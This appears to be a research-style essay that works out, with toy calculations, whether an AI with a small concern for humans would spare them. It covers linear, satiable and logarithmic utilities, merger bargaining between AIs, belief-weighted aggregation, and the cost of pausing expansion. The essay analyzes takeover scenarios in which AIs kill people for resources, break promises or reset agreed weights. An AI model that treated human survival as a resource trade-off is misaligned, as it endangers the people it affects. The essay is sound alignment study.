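A weighted-sum maximizer would not hedge, because its total for any option is linear in w. An option's expected total therefore depends only on the average weight, which is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. Because that is below one half, humans get nothing and the expected total is 0.66. Giving them a 34 percent share as a hedge would lower the expected total to 0.66 × 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.34, or about 0.55. Investors spread their money because losing all of it would hurt them more than doubling it would help, but linear values count equal gains and losses equally.

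The rule is a version of Maximising Expected Choiceworthiness, which treats confidence in an ethical theory like a probability and the theory's rating of an action like a utility. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) describes this approach as the most influential proposal for acting under moral uncertainty, and criticizes it. "Fanaticism" here means that a theory the agent hardly believes determines its choice because the stakes are enormous according to that theory. For example, an AI might think there is a 1 percent chance that a universe given to humans is worth 1,000 times as much as one given to its main value, and a 99 percent chance that it is worth nothing. The expected value of giving humans everything would then be 10 times that of giving them nothing, so the AI would give them everything, again without hedging.

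Uncertainty does help humans if the AI can resolve it before acting. In the example with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, an AI that first learned the right weight would give everything to the main value in 70 percent of cases and to humans in 30 percent. The total value would be 0.9 either way, which is 0.24 more than the AI expects from acting at once. It therefore has a strong reason to investigate first and to keep humans alive in the meantime. Before it investigates, the AI estimates that humans have a 30 percent chance of getting everything, although it never chooses at random.

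### Uses that serve both values

In the calculations so far, every unit of resources has gone to one value or the other. But some projects serve both. Suppose one way of using all the resources has a main utility of 0.995 and a human-regarding utility of 0.6. Its weighted sum is

0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.99105,

which beats the 0.99 from ignoring humans. No resources belong to the minor value here. Its small weight has only changed how the AI carries out a project that it would mostly have carried out anyway.

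Tomasik gives the example of a staple designed with room for a paperclip inside it. An AI that wanted only staples wouldn't use the design. One with a slight concern for paperclips would, as long as it lost few enough staples. With w at 0.01, the AI accepts a trade only if the gain in minor utility is more than 99 times the loss in main utility. In the calculation above, the ratio is 120. Since minor utility can't rise by more than 1, the AI never gives up more than about 1.01 percent of the maximum main utility.

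The same test applies to resources that suit one value better than the other. Tomasik points out that an AI making paperclips would mostly need planets with iron and carbon, while one simulating happy minds would mostly need stars for energy. If a resource provided 60 percent of what the minor value could achieve but only 0.5 percent of what the main value could, the AI would use it for the minor value, again for a total of 0.99105. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that location can matter too, since some groups might care more about the resources of our solar system than about those of distant galaxies. If the AI's concern for humans extended to their home, Earth would be an obvious thing to give them.

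A compromise that works best when two values have equal weight may not be best when one has a weight of only 1 percent. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals. They agree to remove the animals that the ecologists care about least, which gives each side 60 percent of what it wants. At equal weights, this compromise scores 0.6, while a complete victory for either side scores 0.5. If the ecologists' weight is 1 percent, the compromise still scores 0.6, but a complete victory for the welfarists scores 0.99.

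Forethought calls two values "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might together create beings that are both very blissful and very wise. But Forethought considers such joint uses unlikely when both values are linear and each has a highly particular best use of resources. Similar values can even be harder to combine than different ones. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, no single act of worship satisfies both.

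That is a good reason to doubt that an AI would find a project close to ideal for both its main value and humans. But a minor value can benefit from much less. A change that lowered main utility by 0.0001 and raised human-regarding utility from 0 to 0.02 would pass the test, with a total of about 0.9901. A large project would probably offer some changes like this, but it is much less certain that any of them would keep people alive.

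### Living people and likenesses

An AI that looks for joint uses will look for the version of "humans" that best fits its main project. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares compares humans with horses, some of which remain because people like having them around. He argues that an AI with a similar liking for humans would spare them only if it preferred them to whatever "plethora of puppets" it could build from the same atoms. In the comments, he says it is moderately likely that an AI will care slightly about something like humans. But he expects it might build an improved copy of them, which he does not count as sparing anyone.

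The table uses invented utilities to compare three projects at w = 0.01. The machines have a human-regarding utility of 0.6 if the AI's concern extends to likenesses and 0 if it covers only living people. The project with living people has a human-regarding utility of 1 in both cases.

| Project | Main utility | Sum if likenesses count | Sum if only living people count |
|---|---|---|---|
| No humans | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
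| Humanlike machines | 0.995 | 0.99105 | 0.98505 |
| Living people | 0.98 | 0.9802 | 0.9802 |

The AI replaces the people with machines if likenesses count, and ignores humans altogether if they don't, because a project that includes living people reduces the main value by 2 percent. A stricter concern rules out substitutes but also leaves fewer projects that can satisfy it. The people in the last row would survive only if the project reduced the main value by less than about 1 percent. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that flourishing people are hardly ever the most efficient solution to a problem, so they will exist only if the AI cares specifically about people flourishing.

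Substitution is not inevitable, though. Tomasik suggests that some deep ecologists might accept lifelike robot animals in place of real ones, which would benefit the ecologists but leave no room for the animals. He also mentions the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was glad to know that real predators lived in his woods and thought that "robot beasties" would satisfy him less. People can care about the real thing, and an AI might too. It could also care about something in between. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. The payment would serve the AI's main value, and the arrangement might also satisfy a loose concern for humans.

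Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI would gain so few resources by killing humans that even a tiny preference for or against their survival would decide whether it killed them. That holds only if the AI values human survival far more than the resources needed to sustain it. A concern for humans that has a weight of 1 percent and is linear in resources would not lead the AI to set aside even the billionth of its resources that people might need.

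## Paperclips, staples and a 60 percent threshold: agreements made before a merger

If a minor value competes with one larger value and both are linear in resources, maximizing their weighted sum leaves the minor value with nothing. But two AIs that have not yet merged don't have to accept that result, because they can bargain over what their successor will do and either can refuse to merge.

In *trade or merge?* (2008), a post to the early AI mailing list SL4, the computer engineer Wei Dai compared advanced AIs to companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the owners then have to monitor the people who work for them. Two AIs could do better by building a third AI that maximizes a weighted average of their utilities, handing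 over everything they know and own, and inspecting it only once, during construction. Dai thought this might lead any society of AIs to merge into a single agent. Minds that couldn't merge but could rewrite themselves might all adopt one combined utility function, with a trusted third party verifying the change. That process could stall when only two groups remained, because there would be no third party left.

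### Why one AI refuses

Less than two months later, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) gave an example in which this kind of merger fails. One AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if its item fills at least 60 percent of the accessible universe, and 0 otherwise. They can't both succeed, because that would take at least 120 percent of the accessible universe, but both would fail if they fought a ruinous war or took half each.

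A successor that adds the two utilities at equal weights gets the same reward from either item, so it pursues whichever goal is more likely to succeed. Suppose it has a 90 percent chance of success with paperclips and an 89 percent chance with staples. Paperclips score ½ × 0.90 = 0.45 and staples score ½ × 0.89 = 0.445, so the successor makes only paperclips. Changing the weights doesn't help, because once the weight on staples passes about 0.503, the successor makes only staples and the paperclip AI gets nothing. If both AIs know these odds beforehand, the one that would get nothing refuses to merge.

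The table compares the possible arrangements. It assumes that in a war, each AI has a 40 percent chance of winning and there is a 20 percent chance that both are ruined.

| Arrangement | Paperclip AI's chance of success | Staple AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Half the universe each | 0 | 0 |
| War | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Successor that maximizes the equal-weight sum | 0.90 | 0 |
| Fair coin decides which goal the successor has | 0.45 | 0.445 |

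Both AIs prefer the coin flip to war, and both would accept any coin that picks paperclips between about 44 and 55 percent of the time. Dai thought each AI should insist on a chance close to 50 percent, which makes sense if they are equally strong. A reader later asked whether the acceptable odds should depend on who would win a war. They should, because an AI that expects to lose should accept a lower chance.

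As with Diamond's coin, the difficulty is that an expected-utility maximizer can't prefer a toss to both of its possible results. Dai concluded that two rational AIs may be unable to agree on a rational successor but able to agree on an "irrational" one. He thought decision theory was made for individuals, and that agents representing groups may need a broader definition of rationality.

Someone can dismiss Diamond's example by denying that an even chance is fairer than an outright gift. Dai's example is harder to dismiss this way because neither of its AIs cares about fairness. They agree to the coin flip only because one of them would otherwise refuse to merge.

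### Tossing the coin before the merger

One reader replied to Dai that the two AIs could hand over their power, toss a coin they both trust, and only then build an AI that maximizes the winner's utility alone. This successor can be an ordinary maximizer. It never has to prefer a lottery to the prizes in it, because the coin is tossed before the successor exists.

That seems to refute the idea that the AIs need an irrational successor. Dai's observation still holds for the pair, because an onlooker who treated the two AIs as one agent would see that agent choose a coin toss over either of the toss's possible results.

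The AIs have to give up their resources before the coin toss. Otherwise the loser would still control its factories and weapons and have no reason to surrender them. So the AIs need a device that holds the resources, tosses the coin and passes everything to the successor. It could be a simple machine with no goals.

The two AIs may not need a coin if they don't know which goal will turn out to be easier. Suppose both have linear values, and a given amount of metal makes 10 percent more of one item than of the other, but nobody yet knows which. If they divide the metal equally, each can expect 0.525 times what all the metal would normally make. If they merge at equal weights, the successor puts all the metal into whichever item it can make more of, so each AI has a 50 percent chance of getting 1.1 times the normal amount, or 0.55 on average. Both do better by merging, even with an ordinary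 successor. At a weight of 1 percent this rarely works, because the successor would make the minor item only if the metal produced more than 99 times as many of it as of the other.

### A 99-to-1 bargain

Dividing the resources leaves both sides with nothing under Dai's threshold, but not when their values are linear. Suppose a strong AI would win a war against a weak one 99 percent of the time, and the war would destroy a fifth of all resources. Without an agreement, the strong AI expects 79.2 percent of the original total and the weak one expects 0.8 percent. Any deal that gives the weak AI between 0.8 and 20.8 percent leaves both better off, and 1 percent is an obvious choice because it matches the weak AI's chance of winning.

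No pair of weights singles out that deal. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the successor gives the weak AI nothing, which is less than it expects from a war. With equal weights, every division scores the same, including those that one side would refuse. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) lists this among the unsolved problems of designing a machine for two owners. Where the Pareto frontier has a flat stretch, the weights determine only the stretch, and the owners need another way to choose a point on it.

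Critch suggests changing the utilities slightly so that the frontier curves. For example, the AIs could reduce each side's utility by 0.005 times the square of that side's share. Full ownership would then be worth 0.995 instead of 1, so each side would lose little. But to give the weak AI a 1 percent share, the successor would need to put a weight of about 0.49754 on its value. At 0.49749 the weak AI would get nothing, and at 0.5025 it would get nearly everything. The two sides would have to agree on the weight to five decimal places, and that weight would not resemble their relative power.

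Readers of these debates proposed that the AIs bargain over a probability distribution of weights and draw from it once. Here they would build a successor that has a 99 percent chance of serving the strong AI and a 1 percent chance of serving the weak one. The exact weights would hardly matter as long as the favoured side had more than half. Such a draw can reach any point on a flat stretch, since each point there is a mixture of the two ends.

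The commenter cousin it, whose name is Vladimir Slepnev, describes the general pattern. Two AIs that merge should aim for the Pareto frontier. Where the frontier curves, they can build one particular maximizer. Where it is flat, they toss coins to decide which maximizer to become. He expects realistic agents to have more complex preferences than a linear taste for cake, so he thinks the frontier will usually curve and AIs will seldom need the coins. (A successor that multiplied utilities instead of adding them could also choose a single point on a flat frontier, but it would no longer maximize a weighted sum.)

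Critch's mathematics allows for such draws. He assumes that the machine can generate random numbers at the start and use them to choose one plan "once and for all", which it then follows throughout.

### Enforcing a draw or a share

Before they merge, AIs with linear values are indifferent between giving the weaker one a 1 percent share and giving it a 1 percent chance of everything. They can therefore choose whichever is easier to enforce, which is probably the lottery.

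Both AIs have to check that the draw is random and that the successor has the winner's goal. After that they can stop checking, because the successor is pursuing its own goal and has no remaining promise to keep.

A guaranteed share lasts only as long as the successor honors it. Suppose the successor puts a weight of 0.01 on the weak AI's value and has also promised it 1 percent of resources. Breaking the promise would raise the successor's weighted sum, so it always has a reason to do so. With equal weights, the successor is indifferent between keeping and breaking the promise. But if serving the strong AI's value then took even slightly fewer resources, the successor would no longer provide the share.

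The AIs could solve this by giving the successor a goal that makes it want the division. For example, logarithmic utilities would lead it to choose a 99-to-1 split without any promise. The AIs could also divide the resources and stay separate, but then each would have to defend its part against the other indefinitely, and Dai's reason for merging was to avoid that kind of continuing burden.

A draw also gives the loser a reason to back out before the successor takes over. In one procedure that forum writers describe, the AIs build the successor at a site they both monitor, transfer their resources to it gradually, and then shut down. The result of the draw would have to stay secret until the last resources have moved, or the loser will stop sending them.

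Inspecting the successor may also be harder than Dai supposed. He wrote as if an AI's utility function were code that both sides could read. If it is encoded in a large neural network, monitoring the successor's construction won't reveal its goals. Critch notes another problem, which is that a party bargaining before the merger has an incentive to exaggerate what it would get without an agreement, because that may win it a higher weight.

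If the weak AI were the one that cared about people, they would probably die in 99 draws out of 100, but in the other they would be safe with an AI devoted to them. With a share, people would survive at first, but for as long as the successor lasted, they would depend on a promise it might have no reason to keep.

### What a weak value can withhold

In these examples, the weak AI gets something because it can refuse the merger. It owns things the strong AI wants, or it can inflict substantial losses in a war. Pareto optimality alone doesn't guarantee it anything. As Critch points out, a plan that serves one owner and ignores the other is Pareto-optimal, though two nations would be unlikely to agree to it.

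A concern for humans inside a single AI is in a much worse position because it owns no factories and can't leave. Without a bargain, a linear concern with a small weight still gets nothing, and giving it a share would not advance the main value.

This could change if the AI were less unified. Some researchers think of a mind as a coalition of subagents that compete for control of its actions. Suppose the subagent that cares about humans could block or spoil 2 percent of what the main value would otherwise achieve. It would then serve the main value to give that subagent up to 2 percent of resources in exchange for cooperation. The size of this share depends on how much damage the subagent can do, not on its weight, so a low-weight subagent that could interfere would have more bargaining power than a high-weight one that couldn't.

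It is unclear whether advanced AIs will have subagents like this. People may have them, since a minor desire can make someone break a resolution. But an AI that can rewrite itself would have a strong reason to remove a part that demanded concessions for not causing trouble. So the subagent would have to bargain before the rest of the AI could remove it.

An AI with a small concern for humans is also unlikely to secure much for them when it negotiates with others, because it bargains for its whole utility function. If Dai's paperclip AI had linear values and a 1 percent concern for humans, it would give up any concession for humans to get a few more paperclips.

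### When the parties disagree about the facts

Dai's second example concerns two AIs that disagree about the facts. They find an alien safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of its dollar at 2. Each is 90 percent sure of a different combination. If they stay separate, each AI tries its combination and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If they merge and average their beliefs, the successor gives each combination a 45 percent chance. An attempt is then worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, which is less than 2, so the successor tries neither. The AIs foresee this and refuse to merge.

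A better successor would not average the beliefs. Critch proves a general rule for two parties that know each other's beliefs and still disagree. A plan is Pareto-optimal exactly when there are starting weights w and 1 − w such that, at every step, it maximizes

w × P₁ × E₁ + (1 − w) × P₂ × E₂.

E₁ is the first party's expected utility according to that party's own beliefs. P₁ is the probability those beliefs gave to the agent's observations so far, given the agent's actions. E₂ and P₂ are defined the same way for the second party. So the agent multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to the observations, and influence shifts toward the party that predicts better.

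Before the agent observes anything, the best plan maximizes w times the first party's expected utility plus 1 − w times the second's. Each party's expected utility is a sum over the possible observations, in which the utility it expects after each observation is multiplied by the probability it assigns to that observation. Those probabilities still multiply the parties' utilities after an observation occurs. An agent that dropped them and returned to the original weights would depart from the plan that both parties wanted.

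The full version of the cake example, from Critch and Russell, shows how the rule works. A robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, again with utilities of 30 for a whole cake and 20 for half. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it is green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from half a cake. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, they become 0.45 for Alice and 0.05 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 13.5, cutting it scores 10, and giving it all to Bob scores 1.5. Critch and Russell prove that no robot with fixed weights can give both people an expected 27.

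The effect on a minor value can be large. Suppose it starts with a weight of 0.01 and the main value with 0.99, and three independent events may happen. Each event has a probability of 0.9 under the minor value's beliefs and 0.1 under the main value's, so every event that happens multiplies the minor value's odds by nine.

| Events that have happened | Minor weight against main weight | Minor value's share of the total weight |
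|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1 percent |
| One | 9 to 99 | about 8 percent |
| Two | 81 to 99 | 45 percent |
| Three | 729 to 99 | about 88 percent |

If both values are linear and the agent waits for the results before it uses any resources, the minor value gets everything if all three events happen and nothing otherwise. The agreement is then a bet, which the minor value has a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, chance of winning under its own beliefs and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the main value's beliefs. Judged by each value's own beliefs, the bet is better for both than guaranteeing the minor value a 1 percent share. It is worth 0.73 to the minor value and 0.999 to the main value, compared with 0.01 and 0.99 for the guaranteed share. Because the beliefs differ, the frontier is no longer the flat one that made weights useless for linear values.

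At least one of them is badly mistaken about the odds. An outsider who thinks each event is as likely as not would give humans a 1 in 8 chance of getting everything. If the main value's odds are correct, humans have traded a guaranteed 1 percent for an expected 0.1 percent. Whether the bet helps humans depends on how well the side that cares about them predicts.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, points out that such bargains can turn out badly for the group when the merged agent is better informed than the parties it serves, and suggests trying to reconcile the parties' beliefs instead. Critch's theorem applies only once the parties have stopped learning from each other's opinions. Two sensible AIs that disagreed this much would probably compare evidence first, which might leave them little disagreement to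 bet on.

The loser of a bet also has a reason to back out. Critch and Russell note that agreements with built-in bets help only if the parties remain willing to honour them once they know who has won. For such an agreement to hold, an AI whose main value has just fallen from 99 percent of the weight to 12 percent would have to carry on with the plan. It would do so if the original parties had built it to follow the whole plan, but if its main value still controlled the weights, the AI would reset them.

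The values inside one mind may share the same beliefs, which leaves no disagreement to bet on. If an AI uses one model of the world to predict both paperclip production and what will happen to people, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and cancel out. The weights then stay fixed, the agent maximizes Harsanyi's ordinary sum, and a concern for humans that starts at 1 percent stays there. The weights would shift only if the values came with different beliefs, as they might in an agent formed from AIs with different training. Critch suggests that a person whose priorities shifted in this way might feel that they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

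### When one value is more patient

Weights can also shift between values that rest on the same factual beliefs, if one discounts the future less than the other. Pitis illustrates this with an agent that can work or play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5 today and loses half its value with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 today and loses a tenth. Working forever scores 3.00, and playing today and then working forever scores 3.20, so the agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The next day it makes the same calculation with the same weights and plays again, so it ends up playing forever, which scores 1.00.

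To avoid this, the agent has to multiply each value's weight by that value's discount factor as time passes. After one day, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working forever then scores 2.70 and playing another day before working scores 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

Under this rule, a patient minor value gains relative weight every year. Suppose concern for humans starts with 1 percent of the weight and loses 1 percent of its weight per year of delay, while the main value loses 5 percent. After about 111 years, concern for humans has the greater weight. If both values are linear and each year brings a fixed supply of resources that the agent can't store, the main value gets everything until then and humans get everything afterwards. But people would have to survive the first 111 years without any of these resources, and the main value could just as easily be the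 patient one.

Pitis is wary of letting an agent's first preferences control its plans forever, and proposes a version in which the weights drift back towards their starting values. If a minor value was due to get its turn later, this drift would delay or cancel that turn.

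## Keeping humans alive for a billionth of resources

A concern for humans can be satiable rather than linear. If an AI cares whether the people now living stay alive, a limited amount of matter and energy will satisfy that concern completely. Such a concern can get a share of resources even at a tiny weight, without a bargain or a coin toss.

### When the AI buys the slice

Let the human-regarding utility rise in a straight line from 0 to 1 as humans' share s goes from 0 to k, and stay at 1 after that. The main value is still linear, with a utility of 1 − s. For shares up to k, the weighted sum is

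(1 − w)(1 − s) + w × s/k.

Raising s costs the main term 1 − w per unit and earns the human-regarding term w/k per unit. The AI gains by raising s if w/k is greater than 1 − w. Multiplying both sides by k and collecting the terms in w gives

w > k/(1 + k).

Giving humans more than k only reduces the sum, so the AI stops there. For a tiny k, k/(1 + k) is almost the same as k. The AI therefore gives humans the slice if its weight on them is larger than the fraction of resources the slice takes.

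Suppose k is one billionth. At a weight of one millionth, sparing humans adds a millionth to the sum and subtracts about a billionth, so the gain is 1,000 times the loss. At a weight of one ten-billionth, the gain is a ten-billionth and the loss is still about a billionth. Giving humans a smaller slice would also lose more than it gains, so they get nothing.

The same condition holds if there is a threshold and humans die with anything less than k, since the AI still compares k with nothing. But if the first part of the slice does most of the good, the AI may provide only that part. Suppose a hundredth of the slice could keep a small population alive and satisfy half of the concern. At a weight of one ten-billionth, the gain would be five times the value of the resources given up.

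### A sure slice beats a chance of everything

With linear values, a share and a chance of the same size scored the same. Here they don't. If humans get the slice for certain, the sum is (1 − w)(1 − k) + w. If they get a chance k of everything, the main value expects the same 1 − k, but the human-regarding utility is 1 only when humans win, so the sum is (1 − w)(1 − k) + wk. The sure slice is better by

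w − wk = w(1 − k).

At a weight of one millionth, that difference is almost the whole millionth. The lottery is worse because it usually leaves humans with nothing, and when they win, it gives them a billion times the resources needed to satisfy the concern.

The AI might instead draw lots for the slice itself, giving it to humans with probability p. The sum is then (1 − w)(1 − pk) + wp, which is linear in p, so the best p is 1 if w is above the threshold and 0 if w is even slightly below it.

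### Shares that equal the weight

With logarithmic values, a weight of 1 percent gave humans a 1 percent share, and the same match holds at every weight. The AI maximizes

(1 − w) × log(1 − s) + w × log(s).

At the best share, a small increase in s gains as much through the second term as it loses through the first, so w/s = (1 − w)/(1 − s). Cross-multiplying gives w − ws = s − ws, so s = w. With a weight of one millionth, humans get a millionth of resources, 1,000 times the billionth they need. With a weight of one ten-billionth, they get a tenth of what they need, so they could die even though the AI always gives them something.

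Under this formula, a share of zero is infinitely bad, which seems implausible for a minor value. Replacing log(s) with log(s + k) makes the utility of a zero share finite, and the best share becomes w − k(1 − w). At a weight of one millionth, humans get 0.999 millionths. The share is positive only when w is greater than k/(1 + k), the same threshold as before.

### When the main value needs less

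Giving humans their slice takes less from the main value if that value has diminishing returns to resources. Suppose each further twentieth of the universe adds half as much to the main value as the one before. The last twentieth then provides only about a millionth of the main value's total, and the last billionth of resources provides about 2 parts in 100 trillion. A weight of one ten-billionth on humans, which was ten times too small when the main value was linear, is then about 5,000 times larger than necessary. If the main value stopped increasing altogether at 90 percent of resources, the humans' slice could come from the remaining tenth without reducing the main value, so any positive weight on humans would secure it.

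Game-playing programs illustrate both kinds of main value. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* describes how AlphaGo, a program that learned to win at Go by any margin, gave away points late in games it was sure to win. It might lead by 2.5 points with 20 moves left and finish ahead by half a point. Go programs that learned to maximize their margin reportedly play much more aggressively. AlphaGo wasn't trained to help its opponent, so this shows only that a satisfied main value can leave resources free. An AI would still need some minor value that directed those resources to humans.

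Yudkowsky doubts that an advanced AI's preferences will all reach a point where more resources wouldn't satisfy them any better. If training leaves an AI with a hundred untidy preferences, more energy can probably always satisfy at least one of them a little better, and that is enough to make the AI want all the Sun's output. He adds that even a lazy AI might find that building a successor that isn't lazy takes the least effort.

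But an AI with one insatiable preference could still keep humans alive. If its other preferences are satisfied and the insatiable one has a weight of only one thousandth, using a billionth of resources for it adds a trillionth to the sum. A concern for humans with a weight of one ten-billionth is 100 times that, so it could secure that billionth for them. The weight on humans therefore has to be compared with the weight of whatever would use the last resources, which may be a small part of the AI's values.

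### What sparing humans would cost

The figure of a billionth comes from Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes for Redwood Research. He assumes that an AI with full control and no concern for people would kill them as a by-product of growing its industry, perhaps by boiling the oceans or taking the Earth apart. To spare them, it would have to pause this growth long enough to move them into shelters. Pausing would leave it with fewer resources because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach.

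| What the AI preserves | Delay to its expansion | Fraction of resources lost |
|---|---|---|
| People as uploads, meaning scanned brains that run on computers | the time needed to scan them | perhaps a trillionth |
| People in shelters | probably under a month, very likely under a year | probably well under a billionth |
| The Earth as well | probably under a year, less than three at most | probably under a billionth |

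The AI could expand at full speed until it was able to build the shelters, pause while it moved people in, and then continue. After that, keeping them alive would take a negligible share of its resources. Greenblatt estimates that even giving humans a star for the long term would take far less than one part in 10²⁰ of all galactic resources, if the AI is patient and doesn't value resources near Earth more than others. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative, and the figures are his guesses. In the comments, he says sheltering and uploading people would cause comparable delays, so uploading would save less than the table suggests.

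If uploading people really takes that much less than keeping their bodies alive, the AI may prefer to upload them. Suppose the AI's weight on humans is one millionth, and it considers uploads nearly as good as living bodies. Keeping the bodies takes an extra billionth of resources, so the AI does it only if bodies satisfy the concern better by more than one part in a thousand. An AI that thought uploads 99.95 percent as good would scan everyone, including people who regard that as death.

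An impatient AI might have to give up far more to keep humans alive. If it discounts the future by 5 percent a year, it loses about 0.4 percent of its main value by waiting a month, so a weight of one millionth is thousands of times too small to justify the delay. The loss from a month's wait would be less than a millionth only if the discount rate were under about 0.0012 percent a year. Greenblatt mentions this problem, and also the case of several AIs that are racing to expand and can't coordinate. In such a race, an AI that pauses for humans might lose a large fraction of all resources to its rivals.

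An AI might also never get around to keeping humans alive. Redwood Research observes that people and organizations almost never do a good job on tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their other work, partly because attending to them takes resources too. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion would be able to handle such priorities better. He doesn't expect a tiny concern for humans to protect them during a takeover, when killing them might improve the AI's chance of winning.

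The estimates also assume that the AI singles out humans. One commenter pointed out that an AI that cared equally about people, whales and chimpanzees would have far more animals to move and need to separate them from their ecosystems.

### Peaches and apples

The best-known objection to the argument that an AI would spare humans because doing so takes few resources appeared in the comments on Greenblatt's notes. Even if sparing the Earth meant giving up only one galaxy out of a billion, that galaxy would contain about a hundred billion stars, and the AI could do a great deal with them. The commenter compared this to buying fruit. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 buys peaches every time, rather than buying apples 1 percent of the time.

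The shopper would need some other reason to buy an apple, such as a taste for variety. Suppose each extra peach in a week is worth half as much as the one before. The seventh is worth about 8 cents and the eighth about 4 cents, so the shopper buys an apple as the eighth fruit. But a shopper who liked nine other fruits better might stop before reaching apples. The commenter concluded that small concerns don't matter by default, and that they matter only if the AI's preferences have some extra structure.

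Greenblatt replied that he was not assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety. He meant that an AI with a small motivation cares enough to spend between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources on humans, even if it discovers that it is extremely rich. He called the fruit example a "slight preference" instead. An AI with only a slight preference might like humans to survive but still let them die if keeping them alive meant giving up a galaxy.

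This makes his argument valid but moves the disagreement to whether AIs will care slightly in this sense. If "caring slightly" means being willing to give up a billionth of all resources, then an AI that cares slightly will give up that much by definition. Because the share is so small, very little of this kind of caring would be enough, but that isn't evidence that AIs will have it.

### Relative and absolute caring

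The two sides describe different kinds of concern. An agent with a relative concern will give up a fixed fraction of its resources, however many it turns out to have, while one with an absolute concern will give up a fixed amount.

The AI in the earlier example, which would give up at most eight million stars to keep eight billion people alive, has an absolute concern. The table compares it with an AI that has a relative concern and would give up at most a millionth of its resources. Each galaxy has a hundred billion stars, and sparing humans takes a billionth of everything within reach.

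| Galaxies within reach | Stars lost by sparing humans | Most the relative AI would pay | Most the absolute AI would pay | Who spares humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100,000 | 8 million | both |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 million | 8 million | both |
| 1 million | 100 million | 100 billion | 8 million | the relative AI |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 100 trillion | 8 million | the relative AI |

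The absolute AI stops giving up a billionth of its resources to keep humans alive when the universe reaches 80,000 galaxies. It cares about people the same amount in every row, but its weight on them, measured against a main value that runs from 0 to 1, shrinks as the universe grows. With a billion galaxies, the weight is about 8 parts in 100 trillion, which is 12,500 times too small to justify giving up that billionth.

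As the AI's reachable resources grow, the absolute concern becomes too weak to keep humans alive, because doing so mainly requires a delay, and a delay loses a fraction of everything. A fixed loss wouldn't have this effect. With a billion galaxies in reach, the absolute AI would readily give humans the Sun forever, since it would give up as many as eight million stars for them. But if a month's delay loses a billionth of resources, it would wait only about three and a half minutes for them to reach shelter.

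Another commenter's estimate shows how differently the two views treat the same use of resources. Suppose one person needs 100 times their own weight in matter, or about 8,000 kilograms. With that matter, the best computer that physics might allow could do in one second what all present computers would do in about 3 billion years. The commenter thought this ruled out the survival of humans in their bodies. But at 8,000 kilograms each, eight billion people would need only about a hundred-billionth of the Earth's mass, which an AI with a relative concern might treat as negligible.

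Several commenters found relative caring implausible in a very advanced mind. One called it a form of human "scope insensitivity", responding to a problem in much the same way whatever its size, and argued that it would badly damage an AI's general abilities. That would be a serious difficulty for an AI whose main value counted only its fraction of the resources within reach, because it would gain nothing by building faster probes and reaching more galaxies. Logarithmic values avoid this problem. If the total doubles, log(s) and log(1 − s) become log(2s) and log(2(1 − s)), which adds the same constant to every option. The AI therefore always wants more resources, but the best share for humans is still w. Relative caring does require either a main value with diminishing returns or an exchange rate between humans and stars that changes with the AI's wealth.

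Greenblatt also suggests that an AI might care about what it does to people as well as how the universe ends up. He says even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, or kill aliens for their planet when leaving them alone would take so few resources. An AI that felt the same about killing would spare people in every row of the table, because its reluctance would work more like a rule against certain actions than a small weight on an outcome. One reader disagreed that humans have this reluctance, and expected many people to demand violent intervention against a planet whose inhabitants wanted to turn themselves and their children into paperclips.

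### Other small concerns

An AI with one small concern may have billions of others. A commenter on the notes argued that each might get a similar fraction of its resources, and that the galaxies lost through a delay could exceed anything the AI could devote to humans. This objection depends on how much weight the main value has.

If a linear main value holds almost all the weight, the small concerns hardly compete with each other. Each faces the same test against the main value, and because the weights add up to 1, the concerns that pass can't take much in total. Suppose a million small concerns each have a weight of one hundred-millionth and need a billionth of resources. Together they have 1 percent of the weight, and the AI can satisfy them all with a thousandth of resources.

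Crowding begins when small concerns make up most of what the AI cares about. Suppose the AI has no main value, only ten billion small concerns with about equal weights. If each needs a billionth of resources, together they need ten times what exists, so the AI can satisfy only one in ten. Humans survive if concern for them is among the tenth that give the most weighted utility per unit of resources, and get nothing otherwise.

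Yudkowsky makes a similar point with money. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sky. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of the energy it could collect if it left a hole for our sunlight. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had $170 billion, and the same fraction of his fortune is $77.18. He won't send you $77.18 just because he can afford it. If he spent $77 on each possible thing in turn, he would run out of money before he reached three billion, and there are many more possible things than that.

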